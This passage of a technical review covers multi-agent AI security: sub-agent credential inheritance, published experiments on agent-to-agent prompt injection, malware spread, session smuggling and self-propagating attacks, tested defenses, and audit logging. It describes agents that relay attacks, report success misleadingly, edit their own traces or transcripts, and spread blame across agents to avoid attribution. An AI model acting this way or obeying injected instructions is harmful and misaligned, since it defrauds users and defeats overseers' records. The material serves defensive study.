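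Most sub-agents are also used mainly for purposes other than security. Anthropic's reasons for using them include keeping a long search out of the main conversation, running several tasks at once, and reducing cost by using a cheaper model. For these purposes a sub-agent is more like a subroutine than a separate worker, and programmers do not usually give each subroutine its own account.

Inheritance also reduces the number of approval prompts. If a user has allowed an agent to edit files and the agent divides the work among ten sub-agents, then without inheritance the user might have to give the same permission ten more times, and would probably stop reading the requests. Background sub-agents in Claude Code cannot ask for permission, so many would fail without inherited permissions. Claude Code also saves money when it copies a parent's context, because the model provider can reuse its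 earlier processing of an unchanged system prompt, but this saving is not a reason to share permissions.

Perhaps the best argument for inheritance is that a child inherits its parent's restrictions too. If the parent runs in a sandbox that blocks network access, a child in the same sandbox is also blocked, regardless of its instructions. A child with its own identity but no sandbox could be more dangerous. Codex CLI passes both its sandbox and its command rules to new sub-agents, so a parent can't escape them by delegating.

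Separate identities for agents inside one program could also give users false confidence if the agents can read each other's keys. Pi's documentation makes a similar argument against partial sandboxes, which it says "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary."

These arguments are strongest when the parent and child do the same kind of work with the same files. They are much weaker for the reader agent, which opens email from strangers and has no need to send money. They also don't justify giving a child all of its parent's tools. Hermes runs sub-agents inside the parent's program without separate accounts, but still removes some of their tools.

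### When a sub-agent is a separate principal

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of a principal, a sub-agent can be a separate principal in one part of a system but not in another. Within Claude Code, the Plan sub-agent is separate from its parent because it has its own tool list and the software blocks it from editing files. Both run under the user's account, so the operating system doesn't distinguish them. An outside service that receives the same API key from both can't distinguish them either.

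Running each sub-agent as a separate process is not enough to keep secrets separate. Pi's sub-agents do not share memory with their parent, but they run under the same user account. In the three products that Li and colleagues tested, sharing a user account was enough to let one process read another's secrets. They compared these agents with operating systems and concluded that an agent has no principal of its own, because it acts as the user. Of the eight standard identity and privilege mechanisms they listed, none worked in agents as it does in an operating system, and four had no counterpart.

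The payments system can treat a sub-agent as a separate principal only if the sub-agent has a credential that the system can recognize and that other agents can't use. *Agyn* (2026), a paper by the developers of an open-source platform for running agents, describes one way to provide such a credential. The platform places secrets in each container separately, gives the container a short-lived certificate, and checks what the container's identity may access.

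The developers say that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach unauthorized services. Their description supports only the narrower claim that an agent can't leak a key that was never in its container. The agent could still misuse whatever access the container has. Sub-agents started inside one container would presumably share its secrets and certificate, so the reader and payment agents would need separate containers.

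## Experiments with a compromised agent among other agents

The reader agent can influence the payment agent even when the two have separate credentials. How often this leads to harm depends partly on how language models respond to other agents, which researchers can only find out by experiment.

### Whether agents carry out each other's requests

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. A user asked the system to open a file or web page that an attacker had written to look like an error message. According to the message, the system had to run a file in order to read it. In the centrally coordinated systems, the agent that opened the content reported the error to the coordinator, which told another agent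 to run the attacker's code. The first agent didn't need permission to run code, because the coordinator found an agent that had it.

They ran each combination of framework, model, error message and user request 10 times. When a web page delivered the attack, the average success rate was between 45% and 64%, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. Ordinary prompt injections, which told an agent to run the code, worked at most 1% of the time. The averages are not entirely reliable, because the paper gives an average of 58% for one AutoGen setup even though the rates for the four models range from 60% to 100%.

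One agent's refusal did not always stop the attack. In one run, a coding agent refused to write malicious code, so a file-reading agent wrote some and added a warning not to run it. A third agent then ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent put a warning in the code but reported success to the coordinator, which ordered the coding agent to run it.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, compared three ways of getting a model to install malware. The malicious instructions came from a user, from a document the agent retrieved, or from another agent that had read such a document. They tested 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in agents built with LangChain and LangGraph.

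| Source of the malicious request | Models that installed the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 |

Each model was tested with six prompts, each run up to three times, and was counted as vulnerable if any run succeeded. The last row therefore does not mean that every attempt succeeded, although one of the six prompts worked on all 18 models.

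Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people, but the requests also differed in wording. The user's message contained pressuring language that might make a model suspicious. The first agent passed on only the command, to an agent whose only job was to carry out instructions. To separate the two explanations, they needed to send the same bare command from a user. The experiment does show that a malicious request can lose its warning signs when one agent passes it to another.

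They also tested three of the models with a much weaker tool, which could only check whether another computer was responding. An attacker could still misuse the tool when a single agent read the malicious text. With two agents, the second one picked out the network address and ignored the rest in all three cases. But when the tool was a file-search program that can also run commands, all three models installed the malware. Limiting the downstream agent's tools may therefore help, provided those tools can't do more than they appear to.

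Neither group's experiment appears to have been repeated on the models of late 2026, so these rates describe older models. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that the general problem remains. It examined agents with separate operators, models and memories. A single malicious agent could cause up to 100% of tasks to fail and extract up to 94% of the relevant earlier tasks from the other agents. It could also increase running time by up to 3.2 times and the amount of text the models processed by up to 7.7 times. These are the worst results rather than averages, but they show that running agents separately does not by itself contain a malicious one.

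### Attacks that pass from agent to agent

*AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that spreads from one agent to another. An attacker's message persuades an agent to change its own startup instructions, which load at the beginning of every session. The agent then passes the attack on to other agents it communicates with. The test used an isolated, unmodified copy of OpenClaw, the assistant whose sub-agents inherited their parents' credentials in the inspections described earlier.

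*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the whole attack succeeded in 63% of attempts, and in 82% when it arrived in a malicious add-on. In tests that stopped at five agents, some versions spread through more than four on average. Versions that each agent had to rephrase spread through an average of three, because the instructions became garbled.

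Blocking the harmful command did not necessarily stop the malicious instructions from spreading, because an agent could keep them and pass them on without doing any damage. An agent with few permissions could therefore infect one with many, even if each had its own identity. Warnings in the agents' prompts reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%.

Preventing the agent from editing its own startup instructions might have helped more. The attack depended on this ability, which most tasks don't require. But none of the 393 community-written personality templates in a survey protected these instructions from changes requested by other agents.

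### Enlisting a more capable agent in Now Assist

Companies use ServiceNow's software to manage internal requests, such as reports of computer problems. The software's Now Assist agents can find and call on one another. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni had used this feature to get one agent to enlist another for an attack. AppOmni calls the method second-order prompt injection, because the attacker plants instructions in a record that someone else's agent later reads.

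Costello set up an account that could create support tickets but not read other people's. He used it to write a ticket containing instructions for any agent that opened it. An administrator then asked an agent to categorize the ticket. That agent could only read and summarize tickets, but it enlisted a record-management agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give an attacker's account the administrator role.

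Now Assist agents normally act with the permissions of the user who started the interaction, so these agents had inherited the administrator's access. If the record-management agent had used its own identity, with permission only to read and edit tickets, it couldn't have made anyone an administrator. It could probably still have copied the confidential ticket, because handling tickets was its job.

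ServiceNow told Costello that the behavior was intended, and updated its documentation. By default, agents deployed in the same channel joined the same team and could find one another. AppOmni recommends putting agents with different tasks in separate teams and requiring a person to approve sensitive actions. Separate teams would have kept the categorizing agent from reaching the record-management agent. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for these agents, and its account does not include how many attempts failed.

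### Agent session smuggling

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different organisations work together. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack between agents using A2A, in which a malicious agent manipulates the agent that gave it work.

In the demonstration, a financial assistant asked a research assistant for news about the AI market. Before answering, the research assistant used the open session to send requests of its own. In one test, it asked apparently harmless questions that led the financial assistant to reveal its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another, it got the financial assistant to buy 10 shares the user had not asked for. The user would normally see only the final news summary.

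The research assistant did not need permission to trade, because the financial assistant made the purchase with its own authority. Attenuation would not have prevented this, because it does not limit the content of a downstream agent's replies.

Unit 42 recommends that agents present signed descriptions of themselves, which would make impersonation harder, but notes that a trusted agent could still be subverted. It considers human approval the most effective defense, if the approval request appears somewhere the model can't influence. For the share purchase, the request could be a notification from the trading software.

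Unit 42 says the attack could affect any protocol that lets agents hold a continuing conversation and does not reveal a flaw in A2A. Unit 42 had not seen criminals use the method, and it reports no response from the protocol's maintainers. The two demonstrations show that the attack can work but not how often it does.

### Defenses tested with and without the control

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a six-agent system for analyzing financial documents and tried 14 kinds of attack on it, with 50 versions of each. They tested each of four defenses separately, including permissions limited to each agent's role. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all now superseded, and reported the highest success rate among the three. The table groups the attacks by how they entered the system.

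| Defense | User's message | Tool results | Messages between agents | Manipulation of the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| With permissions limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| With signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| With filters between agents | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| With detection of unusual messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
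| With all four defenses | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Limiting permissions by role stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. It did not reduce the success rate of attacks sent in messages between agents, which was still 31%. This fits the distinction between direct and indirect reach. The limits helped more against manipulation of the coordinator, perhaps because an agent given the wrong work often lacked the tools to do it.

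The result for signed messages is harder to explain. In one of the message attacks, a compromised agent hid instructions in its own output, which its software would normally sign. A signature should not stop this, yet the success rate across all the message attacks fell to 2.8%. The test may have used messages without valid signatures, in which case it tested forgery instead.

Paul and Nandy report that the four defenses together reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, although the figures for the separate groups average 3.2%. The defenses added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow, and the filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. They do not report how many legitimate tasks the agents completed with and without each defense.

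#### SEAgent

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how its defense, SEAgent, affects the number of tasks agents complete, though mostly for single agents. SEAgent labels each tool by how sensitive it is and whether its output is trustworthy, and labels agents by whether they come from a verified source. As agents work, it builds a graph of how information moves among them. It blocks an action if the path leading to it matches a forbidden pattern, such as a message from an unverified agent leading to a sensitive operation.

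The table compares an agent's results with and without SEAgent. The attacks come from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office and personal tasks. The other rows come from API-Bank, a benchmark that checks whether an agent makes the right tool calls.

| Test | Without SEAgent | With SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 39.14% | 0% |
| Correct calls, tasks with one tool | 70.33% | 74.73% |
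| Correct calls, tasks with two tools | 79.27% | 71.34% |
| Correct calls, tasks with three or more tools | 63.43% | 67.91% |

SEAgent wrongly blocked none of the tasks with one or two tools and 5.13% of those with three or more. In a second version of the test, which turned on SEAgent's memory component, overall accuracy fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, a drop Ji and colleagues call modest, but accuracy on tasks with two tools fell from 74.39% to 50.00%.

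These tests give little evidence of how well SEAgent stops one agent from manipulating another, because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for such attacks and tried only one example. In it, a web-search agent from an unverified source told a smart-lock agent to open the front door, and the lock agent did so. With SEAgent running, the action was blocked because the path from the unverified agent to the lock matched a forbidden pattern.

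They ran legitimate tasks with several agents but turned off policy enforcement, so the results don't show how many legitimate tasks the policies would block. Success rose from 71.97% to 74.24% on travel tasks and from 52.46% to 63.11% on mortgage tasks. They attribute the reduction in processed text to the memory component, which may also explain the higher success rates.

SEAgent could stop some attacks that the intersection rule allows, because it tracks the influence of untrusted information as well as the chain of delegation. In the invoice workflow, it could trace a path from the malicious email through the reader agent and the coordinator to the payment. But a genuine invoice would follow the same path, so a rule that blocked the false invoice would also block genuine ones. The company could have SEAgent ask a person instead.

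SEAgent might also miss the false invoice if the payment agent learned of it only from the accounting system. The graph treats each tool call as a separate point, so it might not connect the reader agent's call that wrote the record with the payment agent's call that read it. The company would have to label the accounting records themselves as untrusted.

#### Rules on permitted actions

*Bounded Agents* also took its simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, but used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for the legitimate tasks. Across all four areas of the benchmark, the researcher forced harmful actions in 609 combinations of task and attack. Eighteen attacks, or about 3%, succeeded despite the permission rules. In 14 of them, the harmful action was the same type of action as one the task required, as with the false invoice.

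The paper also compares its system with Progent, which checks each tool call against a written policy. In repeated runs, no attack succeeded against either system. Under attack, agents completed 59.7% of banking tasks with Progent, about one percentage point more than with the paper's system. They completed 88.5% of office tasks with Progent and 86.7% with the paper's system. The two sets of rules therefore had about the same effect on task completion, but AgentDojo tests one agent at a time, so these results don't show whether either system would contain an attack that spreads.

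*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) tests a four-agent system whose signed tokens are each tied to one task. It removes the protections one at a time to find which matter most. It also separately counts how often an attacker deceives the reviewing agent and how often an unauthorized action follows. This distinction is useful because a deceived agent does no harm if its credential doesn't permit the action.

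### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments isolates the effect of credential inheritance. Paul and Nandy changed the agents' permissions but did not compare shared credentials with separate ones. Dantuluri and Sundi came closer with their randomly generated delegations, but their broker changed the token's scope, its holder and the checks on its use all at once. They also calculated what a compromised agent could reach, not what other agents would do for it. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) keeps agents' permissions fixed and instead studies why they act on resources assigned to others.

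Comparing studies can't supply the missing evidence either, because in the papers Rashidi reviewed, researchers almost never tested isolation and permission systems against each other on a shared benchmark.

A suitable experiment could run the invoice workflow under four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Reader agent's permissions | Payment agent's permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents share a broad token | 40 | 40 |
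| Both agents share a narrow token | 5 | 5 |
| Each agent has its own token, with the same permissions | 5 | 5 |
| Each agent has its own token, limited to its role | 2 | 3 |

The first and second arrangements differ only in the permissions, as do the third and fourth. The second and third differ only in whether the agents share a credential. The models, instructions, emails and visible tools would have to stay the same throughout. Lupinacci and colleagues found that models tend to treat having a tool as permission to use it, so removing one could change an agent's behavior as well as its access.

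The researchers would count fraudulent payments by the reader agent separately from those it induced the payment agent to make. They would also count the genuine invoices the agents paid. After each attack, they would revoke the reader agent's access and check whether the payment agent could keep working. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations should also examine which unauthorized effects remain possible, even if no agent produced them during the test.

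Some runs should use malicious emails and a real model. Others should use a script that always attempts the attack, as Li and colleagues did when testing coding agents, so that the permission system is tested even when a real model would not attempt the attack. Ten runs of each arrangement would be too few. The researchers would need about 290 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in successful attacks from 30% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level.

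Security theory predicts about the same number of fraudulent payments in the second and third arrangements, since the reader agent could send money in both. The separate credential should make a difference only in the revocation test.

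## What identity-layer logs and workflow traces record, and how well they reconstruct events

Revoking the reader agent's access helps only after someone has noticed the attack and worked out which agent to cut off. The evidence can come from the identity-layer log, the workflow trace, and the logs of the services where the agents used their tokens. Each records something the other two don't, and a compromised agent can falsify some of them much more easily than others.

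### What each record contains

An identity-layer log has an entry for each action the identity service takes on an agent's identity or credentials. Useful entries contain at least these fields, along with the time:

| Event | What happens | Fields to record |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | An administrator or platform adds an agent | Agent, owner, public key, who added it |
| Issue | The service gives an agent a token after it logs in | User, acting agent, token identifier, audience, scope, expiry time |
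| Exchange | The service swaps one token for another | The same fields, plus the identifier of the parent token |
| Refusal | The service turns down a request | User, acting agent, parent token, requested audience and scope, reason |
| Privilege change | An administrator changes what an agent may request | Agent, old and new permissions, who changed them |
| Revocation | An administrator withdraws a token or blocks an agent | Token or agent, who ordered it, reason |

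The log should contain a token's identifier but never the token itself, since anyone who read a bearer token in the log could use it. The parent-token field identifies the token that the agent exchanged for the new one. If a thief steals a token, an administrator can use this field to find every token that agents derived from it.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether an agent broke the rule, however many events the log contains. For example, a company may require every payments token to derive from one the manager approved. Without a parent-token field, nobody can tell from the log whether the agents complied.

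A workflow trace records the work itself. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, divides a trace into spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a tool call, and has a start and end time. All the spans in a job share a trace identifier. Each span also has its own identifier and lists the identifier of the span that started it, so an investigator can rebuild the tree of agents and steps.

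| Span | Fields to record, besides the identifiers and times |
|---|---|
| Whole workflow | Name of the workflow, outcome |
| Call to an agent | Agent's name and version, instructions, final reply |
| Call to a model | Model, text it received, text it produced |
| Tool call | Tool, inputs, result or error, identifier of the access token |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* set out standard names for agent operations. The database company Greptime (2026) reported in May that the conventions were still in development, so their names and fields may change. According to an article from the company TinyFish, the conventions' agent fields identify which software ran but not who authorized it or within what limits. A company would probably have to add the access token's identifier, shown in the last row, itself.

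*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), separates two networks that people often confuse: who passed authority to whom, and where information came from and went. Identity-layer logs mostly cover the first, and workflow traces mostly cover the second. The invoice attack involves both, because false information reaches an agent with the authority to pay.

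The log of the service where an agent uses a token is separate from both the identity log and the workflow trace. For example, only a payments system's log can show that a payment took place. The identity log shows that the agent could have made the payment, and the trace shows that the agent's software reported making it. Some products collect more than one kind of record. CloudTrail, the logging service on Amazon's cloud platform AWS, records both calls to the identity service and authenticated requests to other services.

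### The invoice attack in three records

In this version of the attack, the supplier's email carries an attachment that exploits a flaw in the reader agent's software. The attacker now controls that software as well as the text the model reads, and can request tokens in the agent's name and edit its trace. M1 is the manager's token, and C1 is the coordinator's token for the reader agent.

| Time | Source | Entry |
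|---|---|---|
| 10:01:02 | Identity log | Issued C1 to coordinator. User: manager. Parent: M1. Audience: reader agent. Scope: read mailbox, record invoices. Trace: 7f3a |
| 10:01:04 | Identity log | Issued R1 to reader agent. User: manager. Parent: C1. Audience: email. Scope: read mailbox. Trace: 7f3a |
| 10:01:06 | Email service | Opened message 318. Token: R1 |
| 10:01:06 | Workflow trace | Trace 7f3a, span 12, parent span 11. Reader agent opened message 318. Token: R1 |
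| 10:01:09 | Identity log | **Refused** reader agent. User: manager. Parent: C1. Audience: payments. Scope: send payments. Reason: not permitted for this agent. Trace: none given |
| 10:01:12 | Identity log | Issued R2 to reader agent. User: manager. Parent: C1. Audience: accounting. Scope: record invoices. Trace: 7f3a |
| 10:01:14 | Accounting system | Created invoice 902. Token: R2 |
| 10:01:14 | Workflow trace | Trace 7f3a, span 13, parent span 11. Reader agent recorded invoice 902. Token: R2 |

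The trace on its own looks routine. It shows the reader agent opening an email and recording an invoice, which is its job, but the attacker has left out the request for a payments token. The email and accounting logs also look routine. The payments system has no entry because the attacker never got a token for it.

The identity log shows that the reader agent asked for permission to send money, a permission it has no reason to need. The log doesn't show which email the agent had opened or what the agent did next.

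An investigator can connect the records by starting from the refused request. It produced no new token, and the attacker gave no trace identifier, but its log entry names the parent token, C1. The investigator can search the identity log for other tokens derived from C1, which finds R1 and R2, and then search the service logs for those two, which finds message 318 and invoice 902. The entry for C1 also includes a trace identifier, which the investigator can use to find the trace, though the refused request is missing from it.

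Together, the records show that the agent opened message 318, tried three seconds later to get permission to send money, and five seconds after that created invoice 902. The company can block the reader agent and hold the invoice. It can also examine the original email in the mailbox, which the agent can read but not change.

These are strong grounds for suspicion, though each clue could have an innocent explanation. Trace software sometimes drops spans, for example when a program crashes. An agent may also request a token it doesn't need because a developer misconfigured it.

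### Keeping the records out of the agents' reach

How far an investigator can trust the trace depends on what the attacker controls. If the email had only injected instructions into the model, the agent's software would have kept recording, and the trace would be the best evidence of how the attack began because it would contain the malicious text and the model's response. Once the attacker controls the software that writes the trace, entries may be false, and a missing entry doesn't show that nothing happened. Li and colleagues found that some coding agents can rewrite their own transcripts even without such a takeover.

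The identity service writes its log from the requests it receives, and the reader agent should have no permission to write to that log. The agent can then add an entry only by making a request, and it can't delete the entry for a request that was refused. It can still supply a false trace identifier, or none. The token identifiers are more reliable for joining the records because the identity service generates them.

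The identity log loses this independence if one administrator account controls both the log and the agents, because an attacker who steals that account can alter both. An attacker who takes over the identity service can also write false entries in real time, so the company should compare the identity log with the logs of the services that receive the tokens.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same concern, that "the record is produced by the suspects." It proposes recorders outside the agents' control at five points: when an agent calls a model, calls a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory, or delegates work. The recorders would keep their signing keys in protected hardware, and agents could not instruct them.

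#### Detecting changes and gaps

A tamper-evident log lets an investigator detect changes made after the event. In a hash chain, the software computes a short value for each entry from its contents and the value before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone deletes the refusal at 10:01:09, the values for the later entries no longer match. An attacker with full control of the log could recompute them all, so the company also needs to store a recent value somewhere the attacker can't reach, or sign the entries with a key the attacker lacks. *Auditable Agents* ranks this protection from 0 to 3: no protection, a log that only accepts additions, a hash chain, and digital signatures.

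A valid chain doesn't prove that the log is complete, because software can drop an event before it enters the chain. In HANSARD, each recorder would therefore number the events on its channel. If event 41 follows event 39, an investigator knows that one is missing. Numbering can't reveal an action that never passed through a recorder, such as a reader agent reaching the payments system over an unmonitored connection.

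Nobody has yet built or tested the HANSARD design, and Sardianos and colleagues say they don't know whether a busy system could handle the overhead. *Auditable Agents* reports tests of Aegis, a program by some of the same researchers that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record of it. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. These delays are short compared with a model's response time, which is usually at least a second.

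Aegis also blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. These results show that detailed signed records need not slow agents much. They don't show how well investigators could use the records, since Nian and colleagues did not fully audit any system. Aegis identifies the agent that made a call but not the full chain of agents that delegated the work. An identity log with parent tokens could supply that chain.

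The paper's evidence about existing software is less direct. Nian and colleagues used another of their own tools to scan six open-source agent projects and found 617 possible security problems, 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accepted unchecked input from a model. They argue that software with such problems is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but the scan did not measure the quality of any logs.

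### What the identity log misses

The identity service records an agent's request but not the reason for it. A request for an accounting token looks the same whether the reader agent is about to record a genuine invoice or a false one. Only the workflow trace or the email itself can show which it was.

The identity log also can't reveal misuse within an agent's scope. If the attacker had not tried to get a payments token, the log would contain only three successful exchanges, none of them suspicious. A careful attacker who knows the agent's permissions may never trigger a refusal.

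Most of the log's value disappears when agents share a credential. Suppose all three agents use a service account whose token, S1, permits everything the job requires. The identity log might contain a single entry:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Identity log | Issued S1 to invoice service account. Scope: all 5 permissions |

The attacker can send money with S1, so there is no request to refuse. Only the agents' traces could show which agent made the payment, and the attacker can edit the reader agent's trace.

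If the reader agent had a separate identity with all 5 permissions, the identity service would also grant the payments token rather than refuse it. The log would attribute the request to the reader agent.

The log also leaves out delegations in which agents narrow their own tokens, and any use of a fixed API key.

### How long a thief keeps access

The period of exposure depends on how quickly someone detects the theft and whether existing tokens keep working afterwards. Let D be the time from the theft until an administrator blocks the agent at the identity service, and L the lifetime of a token. If the thief can request new tokens as the agent, one could arrive just before the block. Where services check only the expiry time, access can therefore last for up to

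D + L

If the theft is detected after 6 minutes, the thief has at most about 21 minutes with a 15-minute token, or up to 24 hours and 6 minutes with a 24-hour token.

These figures assume that the thief can renew the token and that the administrator blocks the agent as soon as someone detects the theft. A thief who has copied a single bearer token and can't get another loses access when it expires, so a 15-minute token gives at most 15 minutes of access, even if nobody notices the theft.

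Services can shorten the exposure by asking the identity service on each request whether a token is still valid. Access then ends soon after the administrator revokes it, whatever its lifetime. To reduce the number of checks, a service may reuse each answer for a short time, such as a minute:

| Token lifetime | Service checks only the expiry time | Service checks for revocation every time | Service reuses each answer for 1 minute |
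|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 21 minutes | 6 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 24 hours | 24 hours 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 7 minutes |

The administrator can use the parent-token field to find which issued tokens to revoke. But services that check every request with the identity service depend on it constantly. An agent that makes 2 requests a second causes 120 checks a minute, and an identity service outage stops its work at once.

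An example log entry in the documentation for Google Cloud's *GKE Identity Service (AIS)* records the revocation of a token. The entry contains the token's identifier, its user and issuer, its expiry time, and the operation "revoke." The token had just under 12 hours left when it was revoked, so a service that checked only the expiry time would have kept accepting it for that long.

Once tokens can be revoked, most of the remaining exposure comes from slow detection. The refusal at 10:01:09 could alert someone within seconds. With a shared credential, the company might learn of the attack only when a supplier complains about an unpaid bill. An administrator may also hesitate to revoke a shared account that other agents need. Separate identities therefore probably shorten the response, but neither *Auditable Agents* nor *HANSARD* measures how much time they save.

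### What Microsoft, AWS and Google record

The three largest cloud companies now have ways to distinguish agents in their logs. Their documentation describes what customers can record, but customers must turn on some of the most useful records themselves.

#### Microsoft

The audit log of Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, records when someone creates, updates or deletes an agent's identity. A field called `agentType` shows whether an entry concerns an agent identity, the template for one, or a user account that belongs to an agent. The entries otherwise look like those for ordinary software. For instance, creating an agent identity appears as "Add service principal."

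Another field, `blueprintId`, links an agent to its template. Investigators who find a flaw in one agent can use this field to identify others from the same template. The new agent fields do not name the agent that delegated a task, so they can't replace a parent-token field.

Sign-in logs have an agent filter too. Agents can sign in with a user's permissions or with their own, so their activity may appear in any of four sign-in logs. An investigator has to check all four.

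#### AWS

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types* describes logging for a gateway between agents and their tools. CloudTrail automatically records administrative changes, such as creating or deleting a gateway, and keeps an unalterable record of them for 90 days. It records the agents' requests through the gateway only if the customer turns this on and pays for it. By default, then, a customer could see who set up the gateway but not which tools the agents used.

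AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events* includes a sample of the entry a customer gets for a successful tool call with this logging on. The entry contains the tool's name and the token's identifier, subject, scope, issue time and expiry time, which is an hour after issue. It hides the tool's inputs and results. It also lists identifiers for the gateway's requests to other services, which could help an investigator follow the call further.

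The sample token has no audience or actor field, so its entry would not distinguish an agent from the agent or user it was acting for. Another sample entry, for a refused call with an invalid token, records the network address, client software and error, but no subject or token identifier. It is much less useful than the entry for the refusal in the invoice example, where the reader agent had proved its identity before requesting something it wasn't allowed to have.

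AWS advises customers to create a separate role for each type of agent. If a parent agent takes on a sub-agent's role directly, the customer should put the parent's identifier in the session name so that it appears in CloudTrail. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, this doesn't work when agents communicate through its A2A service, because each agent runs in an independent session. The agents then have to pass a shared identifier with their messages so that investigators can link the sessions. Two running copies of the same type of agent would share a role, although their sessions could have different names.

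#### Google

Google Cloud can give each agent its own SPIFFE identity and tie its access tokens to a certificate. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that, with logging turned on, the logs show the identities of both the agent and the user when the agent acts for a user, but only the agent's identity when it uses its own authority. If the reporting agent described earlier used its own authority to answer an intern's payroll question, these logs would therefore not show the intern's identity.

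According to the same page, agents get access to their own logging by default. Even if an agent can only add entries, an attacker who controls its software could add false ones or leave some out. The company should keep the agent's own entries separate from the records Google's services write about it.

Google Cloud's records, like those on AWS, fall into two groups. *Agent Platform audit logging information* says that customers can't turn off the log of administrative changes. A separate log covers reading and writing data. Google Cloud also has a feature that stores credentials for agents and lets administrators audit who has used them. The documentation for ADK, Google's agent development kit, describes this feature as a preview.

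If someone deletes an agent and redeploys it, its identifier changes, even if its name and code stay the same. To follow such an agent over several months, investigators would need the registration records that connect its old and new identifiers.

### Volume and privacy

Detailed logs can become very large. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail Data Event Logging for Gateway* warns that a busy gateway can produce thousands of entries in a short time. Greptime reports that recording every message as a separate event under the OpenTelemetry conventions produced too many events in long conversations and made them hard to search.

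The identity log is usually much smaller than the workflow trace. The invoice workflow needs six token exchanges, but its trace could include every model call, email and tool result. A company might therefore keep the identity log for years and full traces for a few months. If it deletes a trace too early, investigators will be able to see which agent requested a token but not what led it to do so.

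Traces also contain more private information, including the text of emails and any passwords or bank details that pass through an agent. The AWS gateway log hides tool inputs and results for this reason, and AWS recommends using a random identifier instead of an email address for the token's subject. Even so, a log of who did what and when can reveal a lot about an employee. Investigators also need a protected list that connects the identifiers to people.

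Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping hashes of records for longer than the records themselves. For example, if another party still has a copy of a deleted email, the old hash can prove that nobody has changed that copy, but it can't restore the email if everyone has deleted it. Nian and colleagues list redaction and selective recording among the possible ways to protect privacy, but have not established which of these methods leave enough evidence for an audit.

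### Working out which agent was responsible

Even complete records may not settle which agent caused the harm. The reader agent created invoice 902, the payment agent paid it, and the coordinator gave both of them work. *HANSARD* proposes to answer this by replaying the recorded events with one agent removed. The effect of agent X is

v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm when X is removed)

where P is the probability over repeated replays. If removing the reader agent always prevents the false payment, its effect is 1.

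This measure fails when one agent can take another's place. Suppose a backup reader agent would have opened the same email if the main one had not run. Removing either agent makes no difference, so both have a measured effect of 0. An attacker can exploit this by spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents so that no single one appears to have caused it, which Sardianos and colleagues call attribution laundering.

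They propose two remedies. One is to replay the events with the backup held to what it actually did, which was nothing. Removing the main reader agent then prevents the payment, so the method identifies it as a cause. The other is an index that compares the effect of removing all the agents with the sum of their separate effects:

ρ = (v(all agents) − sum of each agent's v) / v(all agents)

The table applies the formula to three versions of the invoice attack, leaving out the coordinator for simplicity.

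| Agents | Separate effects | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, one payment agent | 1 and 1 | −1 |
| Main and backup readers, one payment agent | 0, 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Main and backup readers, main and backup payment agents | 0, 0, 0 and 0 | 1 |

A value near 1 means that the agents caused the harm together and no single one was decisive. A value of 0 or below is supposed to mean the opposite. In the middle row, the payment agent was decisive but neither reader was, so someone relying on the index would miss the backup reader. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the index behaves in such mixed cases.

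The design also limits what an investigator may conclude from each level of evidence:

| Evidence | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| An account based on an ordinary trace | A hypothesis |
| Protected records, with proof that nobody altered them or left out events on the recorded channels | A description of what the records contain |
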